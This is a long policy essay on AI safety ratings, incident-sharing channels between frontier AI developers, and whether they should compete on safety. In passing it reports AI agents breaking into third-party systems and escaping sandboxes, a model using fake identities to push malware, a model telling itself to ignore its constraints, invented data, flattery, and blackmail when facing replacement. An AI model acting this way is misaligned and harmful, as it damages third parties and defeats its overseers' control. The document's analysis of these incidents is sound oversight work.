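Tesla also advertises its safety record, but less carefully. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA (Senator Markey's office, 2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complained that Tesla had compared crashes that set off its own cars' airbags with a national count of crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. The national count includes many milder crashes, so the comparison favors Tesla. Tesla also counted a crash only if its system had been on in the last five seconds, while the federal order uses 30. Its figures would therefore leave out a crash in which the driver took over six seconds before impact. If companies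 are going to compete on safety, someone independent of them has to choose how it is measured.

### Ratings for AI developers

The nearest thing to a star rating for AI companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). In the Summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and an optional company survey. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, wants the grades to put reputational pressure on companies.

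The index grades what companies say and do about safety, not how often their models cause harm. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use. The summer edition ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because OpenAI ran a broader set of tests. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered the grades on 7 July, and four days later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's tests. Anthropic's models had already broken into other organisations' systems, but neither Anthropic nor anyone else had found out. The reviewers therefore could not have taken either company's incidents into account.

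An index of this kind is more useful for holding companies to their promises. Axios reports that the reviewers found four leading developers had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. The index can also reward openness, since ten of its 37 indicators concern information sharing. For an earlier edition in 2025, the Future of Life Institute checked whether Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had frameworks for reporting serious incidents, and found no information about one at any of them. OpenAI has since published its framework on misaligned models.

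How an index combines its grades affects the result, as it does for cars. Anthropic's overall grade of C+ includes a D+ for existential safety, which covers its plans for keeping control of very powerful AI. If the index used Euro NCAP's rule that the weakest stage sets the rating, Anthropic and OpenAI would both get a D+.

Safety benchmarks are closer to crash tests, because they measure what a model does. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, launched one called AILuminate in December 2024. It sends a model thousands of hazardous requests, on subjects from weapons to self-harm, and counts the unsafe answers. Like NHTSA's stars, the grade is relative. A model graded "Good" gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many unsafe answers as a set of reference models. MLCommons keeps many of the requests secret so that developers cannot train for them.

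A chatbot that refuses to explain how to build a bomb may still escape from a sandbox when it is working as an agent. Safety scores can also mislead by reflecting general ability. Richard Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that results on many safety benchmarks closely followed models' general ability, so a developer could appear to make its model safer just by making it more capable.

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test some AI models before release, mostly under voluntary agreements. They look for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and for weaknesses in safeguards. Much of what they learn goes only to the developer and to officials.

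The American centre has published at least one direct comparison, reporting in September 2025 that agents built on one of DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. A business could use a figure like this to choose an AI agent, and publishing it doesn't reveal how anyone trains a model. The centre's job includes promoting American AI, so its results call for some caution, but others can repeat the test because DeepSeek's models are free to download.

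| Rating | What it measures | Who can check it | Whether buyers use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Companies' policies and conduct | Anyone, for the public evidence. Some survey answers have to be taken on trust | Little sign of it |
| AILuminate | Unsafe answers to hazardous requests | MLCommons. Outsiders can try only the public requests | Possibly some businesses, but nobody seems to have measured it |
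| Government tests | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Mostly the testers and the developer | Seldom, because few results are public and comparable |

### Could AI developers compete this way?

A good safety rating would protect secrets better than an incident report. Testers could use a model as a customer does and publish a score without revealing the developer's training rewards or failed fixes to rivals. Such a rating would be valuable to a developer that is careful but can't prove it.

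It is hard to find a test that predicts harm and keeps predicting it. NHTSA has used the same crash speed since the 1979 models, and researchers can check whether its star ratings predict deaths because thousands of people die on the roads each year. AI has no comparable record of harm, and developers replace their models within months, so a model might no longer be in use by the time anyone could confirm that its score predicted incidents.

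AI models may also behave differently when they detect a test. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run cleanly only during the test. An AI model could do something similar without anyone intending it. A model can also mistake a real situation for a test, as when Anthropic's Mythos 5 treated its environment as a simulation and attacked real systems. In either case, the model's behaviour in a test is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

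A safety rating also increases what a company gains from a rival's accident. In the earlier example of two developers, the first stopped sharing its full report once that gain rose from $0.5bn to more than $0.8bn, and a popular rating could easily shift another $0.3bn of business. The account of the package flaw would still be worth sharing until the gain reached about $1.83bn. Ratings would therefore mostly discourage companies from sharing the training lessons.

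A safety rating could encourage or discourage incident reporting, depending on its design. If it counted reported incidents against developers, it would penalise the one that searched its records most thoroughly, and Anthropic would have scored better by not reviewing its 141,006 test runs. A rating could instead give credit for prompt and detailed reports, whatever they revealed, while separate tests assessed model behaviour. That would reward candour only about incidents the raters could confirm, and a developer could still improve its grade by reporting the harmless ones.

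Car makers compete on star ratings, but the law still requires them to tell NHTSA within days when a self-driving car kills someone. If AI developers competed on safety without such a law, customers would learn more about models' test results, but developers might learn less about failures in one another's deployed models.

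## How the existing channels between AI developers work

A safety rating can show customers which model did badly in a test, but other developers need to know why the model failed and what to change. AI developers have one working channel for sharing that information, the Frontier Model Forum's (FMF) agreement of March 2025. A second channel, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), is still a draft, and four of the six companies in the FMF agreement have not joined the group behind SAFE.

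### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Frontier Model Forum has had a mandate to set up sharing between companies since its launch in July 2023. According to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, Forum staff spent about a year working with members' experts and lawyers to decide what companies could share and which legal protections they needed. During that time, the Forum also tried a simpler form of sharing by briefing researchers at other member companies on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) that Anthropic was publishing, and on OpenAI's threat intelligence reports.

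All six members signed the agreement: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A company that wants to share something must first fit it into one of three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality. The Forum's examples include jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it, including who the attackers are and how they get in.
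- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously.

Companies that receive the information may use it for nine purposes listed in the Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief: threat detection, safe development, incident preparation, model evaluation, safeguard improvement, safety research, internal safety policies, misuse monitoring, and finding flaws in their own systems. "Safe development" includes creating artificial training data to correct a known safety gap. A company can therefore change its own training because of a rival's report, as long as it does so for safety.

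The limits on use mainly protect the sender's intellectual property, while the narrow categories mainly reduce the antitrust risk because they exclude prices and launch dates. The third category is the most commercially sensitive, because rivals who receive a warning that a model has become good at hacking also learn how good it is. The Forum says that its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and ensure antitrust compliance. In its public accounts, however, the Forum does not explain who checks how recipients use reports or what happens to a recipient that breaks the rules.

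The members' lawyers also have to consider export-control law, which can restrict sending technical information abroad or showing it to a foreign colleague at home. This matters to frontier developers because they employ people from all over the world. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, asked for clear guidance on what companies can share under export-control and antitrust law. He also asked when the public could obtain information that a company had volunteered to an agency.

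### What the agreement has achieved

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared the information the agreement covers, including security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to write guidance on how models should respond to biology and hacking questions that could serve good or bad purposes, and to build datasets to test the responses. In May it added that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

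Outsiders can't verify any of this. The Forum's two accounts don't include the number of reports, any indication of how many members contributed, or an example of a flaw that one company fixed because another had warned it. Aviation's exchange can at least cite its work on false terrain alerts. The Forum has a good reason not to publish its jailbreaks, because criminals could use them, but publishing the total number of reports wouldn't help criminals or competitors.

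Events in the summer of 2026 give indirect evidence of how well the Forum works. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs since late May, but Anthropic searched its own records only after OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July. If OpenAI sent a warning through the Forum in June, it didn't prompt that search. More probably, nobody sent one, because OpenAI had not yet worked out how serious the problem was. The agreement is voluntary, and even a member eager to share can't pass on lessons from a problem it doesn't yet understand.

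### The failures it leaves out

The Forum describes its scope as deliberately narrow. It wants the teams working on the gravest risks to receive information they can act on, without having to sort through reports of everyday problems. Many of the failures that developers have disclosed are everyday problems:

- ChatGPT flattered its users after a change to its training.
- Faults in Anthropic's servers made Claude give worse answers.
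- An OpenAI model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data.
- Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

*A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Haiku filled in a tip form on a police site after Anthropic asked it to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The police system marked the tip as spam. Nobody attacked the model and it showed no dangerous ability, but any developer that trains agents on live websites could make the same mistake.

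Read broadly, the first category could cover some of these cases, since a chatbot that flatters people is not functioning as intended, but the Forum's examples of vulnerabilities all involve somebody getting around a model's safeguards. One of OpenAI's six September disclosures is harder to place because it resembles a jailbreak that the model carried out on itself. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* describes an unreleased model that wrote jailbreak-like instructions into its own notes, telling itself to disregard its normal constraints.

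Break-ins by autonomous agents clearly belong in the third category, but a report on what an agent can do need not explain how it came to do it. Members could probably share details of the rewards that taught OpenAI's agents to look for ways out of a test, and recipients could use those details to train safer models. However, the Forum's description doesn't require members to include them.

### What SAFE would require

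SAFE is a project of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that Nvidia announced in July 2026, days after the Hugging Face break-in became public. The alliance published the draft for comment on 4 August. Members would report three kinds of event:

- An AI system accesses or exploits a third party's system without authorisation.
- It breaches confidential information.
- It keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

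They would also report certain near misses. Axios quotes the rule that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A company would have to report an event even if its model believed it was in a simulation, as Anthropic's Mythos 5 did.

These triggers would probably catch another case involving Mythos 5, which Anthropic disclosed in October. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into accepting malware. Associated Press reports that Anthropic found it "very difficult" to turn the model away from the attack, even by telling it the people were real. But SAFE would miss the false police tip, because Haiku used a form open to everyone. It would also miss flattery and invented data, so neither channel is designed for the failures ordinary users are most likely to encounter.

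Members would have to preserve prompts, records of what the agent did, its calls to other software, and the identities, permissions and passwords it used. Much of this passes through the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and carries out its actions. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared the harness to an aircraft's flight recorder and suggested giving security experts access to it after an accident. Preserving the evidence does a developer little commercial harm, but handing over long records of an unreleased model at work could do a lot.

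The table applies SAFE's deadlines to the break-in at Australia's Medicare website, which OpenAI discovered around 12 August. Each period is assumed to start on the day of discovery. Cybersecurity Dive reported the 72-hour limit.

| Step | Deadline | Date in the Medicare case |
|---|---|---|
| Tell affected organisations | As soon as possible | Mid-August |
| Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data | 72 hours | 15 August, if any data had been exposed |
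| Send SAFE a confidential first report | Four business days | 18 August |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate | 30 days | 11 September |
| Report on repairs | 90 days | 10 November |

OpenAI emailed the Australian agency on 10 September. A SAFE member might have had to publish as early as the next day. The draft allows members to delay publication for legal reasons but does not mention commercial secrecy, though a company's lawyers could probably present most commercial objections as legal ones.

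### Who would hold the reports

The alliance would receive and analyse the reports, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The Linux Foundation, the open-source software non-profit that now runs the alliance, says that SAFE should operate neutrally, with no single company or part of the industry in control. It cites NASA's reporting system for pilots as a model.

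Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, thinks the draft leaves out what makes NASA's system work. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, he describes flying into restricted airspace near an airport because another radio call drowned out part of an instruction. The controller had told him to remain clear, but he heard that he was cleared to enter. He reported his mistake because NASA doesn't punish pilots or sell them anything, and because filing promptly gave him limited immunity for an accidental violation.

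SAFE has no public body, and it gives developers that file reports no special protection from fines or lawsuits. Investigators might even demand the report itself. In September, Zaheed Kara recommended in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that governments try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly. One of Accascina's readers doubted that legislators would offer AI companies immunity after a summer of break-ins. A narrower promise might be easier to pass, such as one that regulators won't use a SAFE report as evidence but may still punish what they discover by other means. Only legislation could make such a promise binding on everyone who might sue.

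Accascina also wants individual reports to stay confidential but their lessons to become public, with narrow, time-limited exceptions. The company involved could correct errors and point out dangers but would not have the final say on publication. This seems right, because a company deciding alone could easily mistake a danger to its reputation for a danger to the public.

### Who has joined, and who hasn't

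Companies can join the alliance without agreeing to report incidents. In September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments, and no revised draft seems to have appeared since. The software company GitLab joined in October, but its *Building AI security in the open* (2026) discusses open tools and does not mention SAFE. An Nvidia security executive told Axios in August that there had been "very little pushback" against the proposal, but companies often welcome a proposal that doesn't yet commit them to anything.

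The developers behind the summer's best-known incidents were not in the Open Secure AI Alliance to push back, either. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported on 9 October that the members included Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Amazon joined during the summer, according to ITmedia's *「AIエージェントはモデルだけじゃない」 NVIDIAらが説く“エージェント防御”の勘所と共有の仕組み* (2026). NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, as a founding partner.

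| | In the alliance | Not in the alliance |
|---|---|---|
| **In the Forum** | Amazon, Microsoft | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI |
| **Not in the Forum** | Mistral, SpaceXAI and more than 100 others | Many others, including some start-ups |

When asked why OpenAI was absent, Mark Weatherford of Nvidia said that the Linux Foundation was still vetting hundreds of companies, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had applied. He accepted that some members would wonder whether sharing was best for their business. The alliance also campaigns for open models, which anyone can download and run, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. Anthropic and OpenAI earn most of their money from models that customers can't download, so they may not want to report their worst failures to a group that promotes open models. An incident exchange would probably attract a wider range of members if it were separate from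 the campaign.

Since February, the Forum has planned to try sharing information with frontier developers outside its membership. This would reach SpaceXAI or Mistral sooner than waiting for OpenAI and Anthropic to join SAFE would. Meserole told Congress that strengthening existing channels would be quicker than creating new ones. He is probably right, but he runs an existing channel and so has an interest in making that argument.

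Official reporting doesn't reliably spread lessons between developers. Kara notes that Californian officials decided the Hugging Face break-in fell below their reporting threshold. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but European rules do not require developers to routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry. According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, people outside the companies who find a flaw have to contact each developer separately, because reporting it to one does nothing to speed a report to the next.

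### Why it is hard to hide the source

Airlines can share data anonymously partly because there are so many of them. Suppose a reader knows which companies could have written a report, and each new detail is true of half of those still possible. After k details, the number of candidates left is roughly

number of companies ÷ 2^k

| Details in the report | Forum members left | Airlines left |
|---|---|---|
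| None | 6 | 46 |
| One | 3 | 23 |
| Two | 1 or 2 | 11 or 12 |
| Three | 1 | About 6 |
| Five | 1 | 1 or 2 |

The 46 airlines are those that MITRE counted in ASIAS, the American flight-data exchange. A Forum member that receives a report can rule itself out, which leaves five candidates. Two details, such as "the developer sells a coding agent" and "the model was unreleased", could then be enough to identify the source. Real details are often correlated, so each additional one may rule out slightly fewer companies, but a single unusual detail can be enough to identify a company.

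The SAFE alliance has more than 120 members, but that number is a poor guide to how well the exchange would protect a developer's identity, because very few members train frontier models. Two details that each ruled out half the members would still leave about 30 possible sources, whereas a single mention of a new training run would rule out most of the 120.

AI incidents are also more distinctive than aviation incidents. Two airlines that fly the same Boeing model into the same airport produce much the same records, but each AI developer trains its own models, which may have recognisable patterns of behaviour. In September the research lab Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. Associated Press reports that Transluce could not confidently link the attempts to OpenAI, but found them consistent with earlier activity it had attributed to the company's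 agents. Engineers at a rival developer would have much more practice than Transluce at guessing whose model was involved.

### Ways to share without exposing the source

A neutral analyst could read the full reports and send out only the lessons, as MITRE does for airlines. The analyst can notice that three companies have the same problem without knowing about each other. But a lesson detailed enough to be useful may still identify its source. The analyst would also hold a collection of every developer's worst failures, which hackers would want to steal and a court might order it to hand over. The work also needs funding, and if the developers provide it, the analyst has a reason not to upset them.

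**Pooled counts** hide each company's number in a total, but six companies make a very small pool. If the Forum announced that its members had 12 serious incidents in total, a member with four would know that the other five had eight between them, and five members who shared their counts could work out the sixth's exactly.

Counts can also mislead, and they don't show what needs fixing. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*. Developers run hundreds of thousands of tests, so even a low failure rate produces an alarming total. Suppose one developer has 3,000 failures in 200,000 tests and another has 1,000 in 20,000. The first has three times as many failures, but its failure rate is 1.5%, against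 5% for the second. The pooled rate of 1.8% hides which company has the bigger problem, but publishing each company's number of tests would reveal the scale of its research.

Delayed release makes it harder to connect a report with a particular week's events. An exchange could also wait until it had several similar cases and describe them together. If it waited for five cases and its members had one every two months, the first report would be eight months old when the fifth arrived. By then, other developers could have suffered the same failure, and the models involved might be out of use.

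**Sharing only the fix** works well when the flaw is in a product that many companies use, like the package service in the Hugging Face break-in. The Linux Foundation suggests that SAFE could similarly publish reusable tests, detection rules and recommended settings. But attackers can study a fix to find the flaw behind it, then use that flaw against companies that haven't installed the fix.

A company can seldom send others a fix for a training failure, but it can often send a test. A developer whose agents broke out of a sandbox could share a set of tasks that can't be completed by permitted means. Other developers could run the tasks on their own models and see how often the models try to escape. Anthropic has published a result of this kind for Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. A developer that receives such a test can learn whether it has the same problem, but not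 who had it first or which rewards caused it.

The test does not show how to fix the problem, and a careless developer might train its model to pass without improving its behavior elsewhere, much as some car makers strengthened mainly the side of the car that testers crashed. Still, a shared test probably balances safety and secrecy better than the other methods, and the datasets the Forum has built suggest that its members can agree on how to make one.

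Developers can use cryptography to compute a total without showing anyone their individual numbers. Suppose developers A, B and C have had four, one and seven incidents. Each splits its number into three random-looking parts that add up to that number, ignoring the hundreds, so 104 counts as 4. It keeps one part and sends one to each rival.

| | Part held by A | Part held by B | Part held by C | Sum, ignoring hundreds |
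|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's number | 31 | 58 | 15 | 4 |
| B's number | 72 | 9 | 20 | 1 |
| C's number | 44 | 83 | 80 | 7 |
| Column total, ignoring hundreds | 47 | 50 | 15 | 12 |

Each developer announces only its column total. The three totals add up to 112, so the answer is 12. B has seen 58 from A and 83 from C, which look random and reveal nothing about either company's incidents. Researchers in Boston have used this kind of method to measure pay gaps across local employers without seeing any employer's payroll.

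Members could use the same approach to answer a more useful question, such as whether at least three of them have seen agents falsify their own records. A developer might be more willing to describe its failure if it knew that others had experienced the same one. But the mathematics protects only the inputs. A and B can still combine their numbers and subtract them from the total to find C's. C can also enter two when the true number is seven, and members cannot use the method to explain an incident that nobody thought to ask about.

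None of these methods can give five close rivals a detailed account of a training failure and keep its author anonymous. A developer sharing such an account may do better to sign it and rely on the contract. Recipients can then ask questions, which is difficult with an anonymous report, and airline safety staff already talk this way at their conferences. The developer would then have to trust its rivals not to repeat the story to its customers.

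## Whether frontier developers could stop competing on safety

Airlines have a norm against competing on safety, so an airline that shares a failure can count on competitors not to use it in their advertising. Frontier AI mostly lacks the conditions this norm depends on.

### What the airline norm depends on

Frontier developers build their own models, whereas airlines buy their aircraft from other companies. Developers do share chips, software packages and tests, and their models tend to fail in similar ways. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) urged every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it. But each failure reflects badly on the company that trained the model.

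The norm against competing on safety also depends on regulators setting a minimum standard. An American airline can't carry passengers until the FAA has approved both the airline and its aircraft, so a passenger who unknowingly picks the least safe airline still gets a fairly safe flight. No American law requires an AI developer to pass a safety test before it releases a model. If careful developers stopped criticising careless ones, customers would lose one of the few warnings they get.

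In June 2026 Amodei called for minimum safety rules modelled on the FAA's, with mandatory outside testing and an agency that could block dangerous models, according to The Decoder. OpenAI has also said it would support a federal law on catastrophic risks, Asianet Newsable reported. But Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) found in early December that eleven weeks of such appeals had produced no new laws.

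AI developers can use safety as a selling point in a way that airlines can't. Passengers can't tell which of two good airlines is safer, but AI customers notice reliability, which overlaps with safety. A bank that tries two coding agents for a month may well find out which one deletes files or invents data. Customers can't easily compare incident records, though, and OpenAI's revenue kept growing after the Hugging Face break-in.

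Aviation technology changes so slowly that a lesson about an aircraft can stay useful for decades. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and two more models on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentator's blog post. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a lead of a few weeks is valuable, and engineers have little time to write up failures. But lessons about how to run a test safely will outlast any one model, so developers can still benefit from sharing them.

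Frontier AI differs most from aviation in how closely safety knowledge is tied to the product. Many methods for making a model safer also make it more useful:

- In 2022 OpenAI trained versions of its GPT-3 model on people's rankings of their answers. The method made the models invent facts about half as often in some tasks. People also preferred a trained model to the original, which was more than 100 times its size.
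- In 2024 OpenAI taught its reasoning models to consider its safety rules before answering. They resisted more jailbreaks and also refused fewer harmless requests.
- A developer that stops its coding agent from cheating on tests gets an agent that is less likely to break out of a sandbox, and customers get code that works.

Filters, sandboxes and alarms are easier to share because they do little to improve the model itself. A developer has a reason to hesitate before sharing a safety method that also improves its product, though OpenAI still published both of its methods.

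METR ran into the same overlap when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Before publication, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

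Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions as a way to protect commercially sensitive information and as a safety measure, since the details could help others go faster. The safety argument is reasonable, but outsiders can't check it, and it supports the same redactions as Anthropic's commercial interest does.

### How far developers compete on safety now

Anthropic openly competes on safety and calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says this works partly through hiring. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Anthropic also uses reliability as a selling point,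 and its statement of purpose, quoted by Felstead, promises "systems that people can rely on".

Competition on safety rewards companies for practices they can announce, but rewards them less for admitting failures. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 had often chosen blackmail in a fictional test where it faced replacement. Fortune's *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* described a backlash on social media and raised the concern that other developers would disclose less to avoid one.

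Competition can also lower standards, and the two leading developers have written this possibility into their policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers the case of a rival that develops or releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may reduce its own safeguards against the same danger, but only if it:

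- judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it could not make a model safe enough. Under the policy it adopted in February 2026, it would delay only if it considered the risk of catastrophe significant and believed it had a significant lead over its competitors. Tech Trenches describes a later pledge by Anthropic to slow down, but only if every rival did the same.

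These clauses give companies an awkward reason to read one another's incident reports. If a report showed that a rival's dangerous model had no working safeguards, OpenAI could use it to help justify weakening its own safeguards. Anthropic could conclude from a report of a rival's strong unreleased model that it no longer had a significant lead. A sharing agreement should therefore forbid members from using reports to justify relaxing their precautions.

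Anthropic has since taken one precaution that doesn't depend on its rivals. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said this was not a response to any incident, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can confirm the delay. Outside evaluators could check this, but they would need to see the training plans that Anthropic least wants competitors to know about.

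### What rivals have done together

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models. Each relaxed some of the safeguards around its models for the tests. They published the results that August.

| Tester | Models tested | What it looked for | What it published about its rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Obeying the right instructions, resisting jailbreaks, inventing facts, scheming | Good at obeying the right instructions, but weaker than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks. Refused up to 70% of questions in tests for invented facts |
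| Anthropic | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Flattery, help with misuse, self-preservation, undermining oversight | o3 was at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with misuse |

The testers found problems without learning how the other company trained its models, so the exchange revealed few secrets. It also showed that rivals can publish unflattering results about each other and still talk to each other. But the companies remained commercial rivals. That summer Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking the terms of service, but still allowed access for safety tests. Neither company seems to have published a second round of tests by December 2026.

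In a September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside each frontier developer with access similar to an employee's. They would check safety practices, examine how the company trains its models and report incidents. Anthropic committed to the proposal immediately, and Sam Altman promised within hours that OpenAI would do the same. This is probably the best recent example of one developer's safety commitment leading a competitor to match it.

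The details took longer to settle. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", but as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over publication, according to sources quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

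On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had office space, company computers and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly question these redactions without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators start with less access, and those at the lowest level need Anthropic's approval to publish.

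OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In the newsletter article *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements gave them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. He later wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company had fully delivered, partly because both had intellectual property to hide.

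METR is one of OpenAI's four assessors, so it now works with both companies. It could notice flaws they share, much as MITRE does for airlines. One proposal in the negotiations would have barred evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would have protected secrets, but nobody could have compared the two companies' failures from the inside. A better rule would let an evaluator warn both companies about a shared flaw without telling either where it had appeared first.

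The White House accord of September also called for independent evaluation. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies that signed it agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January 2027.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun discussing a common standards body before Amodei's essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they later planned to launch one without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It doesn't seem to have opened by early December. Such a body could at least agree on what counts as an incident, but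 its founders would be setting rules for their competitors.

### Should safety be taken out of competition?

People who want developers to stop competing on safety argue that a company loses ground to its competitors if it is cautious alone. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Tech Trenches. If every developer had to take the same precautions, none would lose ground by taking them. Felstead describes the race as a collective action problem, much like the free riding that discourages companies from sharing reports.

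The usual objection to a voluntary agreement not to compete on safety is that it won't last and may protect the developers who lag behind. Amodei himself now says that only a law can make every developer comply. Even a good law might give companies little reason to exceed the minimum, a problem Voss complained about in aviation.

Developers could share incident reports and still advertise their test scores and outside audits, if they promised not to use a rival's confidential reports to win customers. This promise resembles Voss's narrower version of the airline norm. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement already comes close to it, because marketing is not among the nine purposes for which members may use shared information. The promise would also restrict competition much less than an agreement to stop advertising safety.

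Supporters of competition can point out that it works without action by Congress. Altman matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators although no law required him to. Companies also depend on employees who care about safety. Axios reported in November that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released. A developer that ignored such employees might lose them to a competitor.

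Amodei admits that a company has more influence when it is ahead, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the influence isn't worth the acceleration, since he considers even Anthropic's precautions woefully inadequate. The race to the top also gives a developer little reason to tell a rival privately how to fix a failure, because nobody outside the two companies would know it had helped.

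The third position is that large developers would write any shared norm to suit themselves. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's legislative plan "regulatory capture". He argued that big companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that compliance would be impractical for the many businesses that make small custom models.

Amodei's answer is to apply the rules only to frontier companies. Safety advocates also worry about exempting smaller companies, because people can download some smaller models and remove their safeguards. The problem is easier to solve for incident sharing, since reading a warning takes a start-up little effort. An exchange could send security warnings to any developer that agreed to keep them confidential, and require full reports only from the largest developers. Developers of open models need these warnings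 before release because they can't recall a model afterwards.

Chinese developers are harder to include. Anthropic argues that democracies must stay ahead in AI and should avoid helping the Chinese Communist Party catch up. A full account of a training failure could save a Chinese competitor months of work, so American developers have a reasonable case for withholding it.

The case is much weaker for a flaw in a widely used software package. If a Chinese developer's agents escaped through the same flaw, they could attack American companies and damage trust in everybody's models. American developers would therefore gain by warning Chinese ones. The White House has set up an incident-reporting hotline with China, which might carry such a warning even if the companies won't speak to each other.
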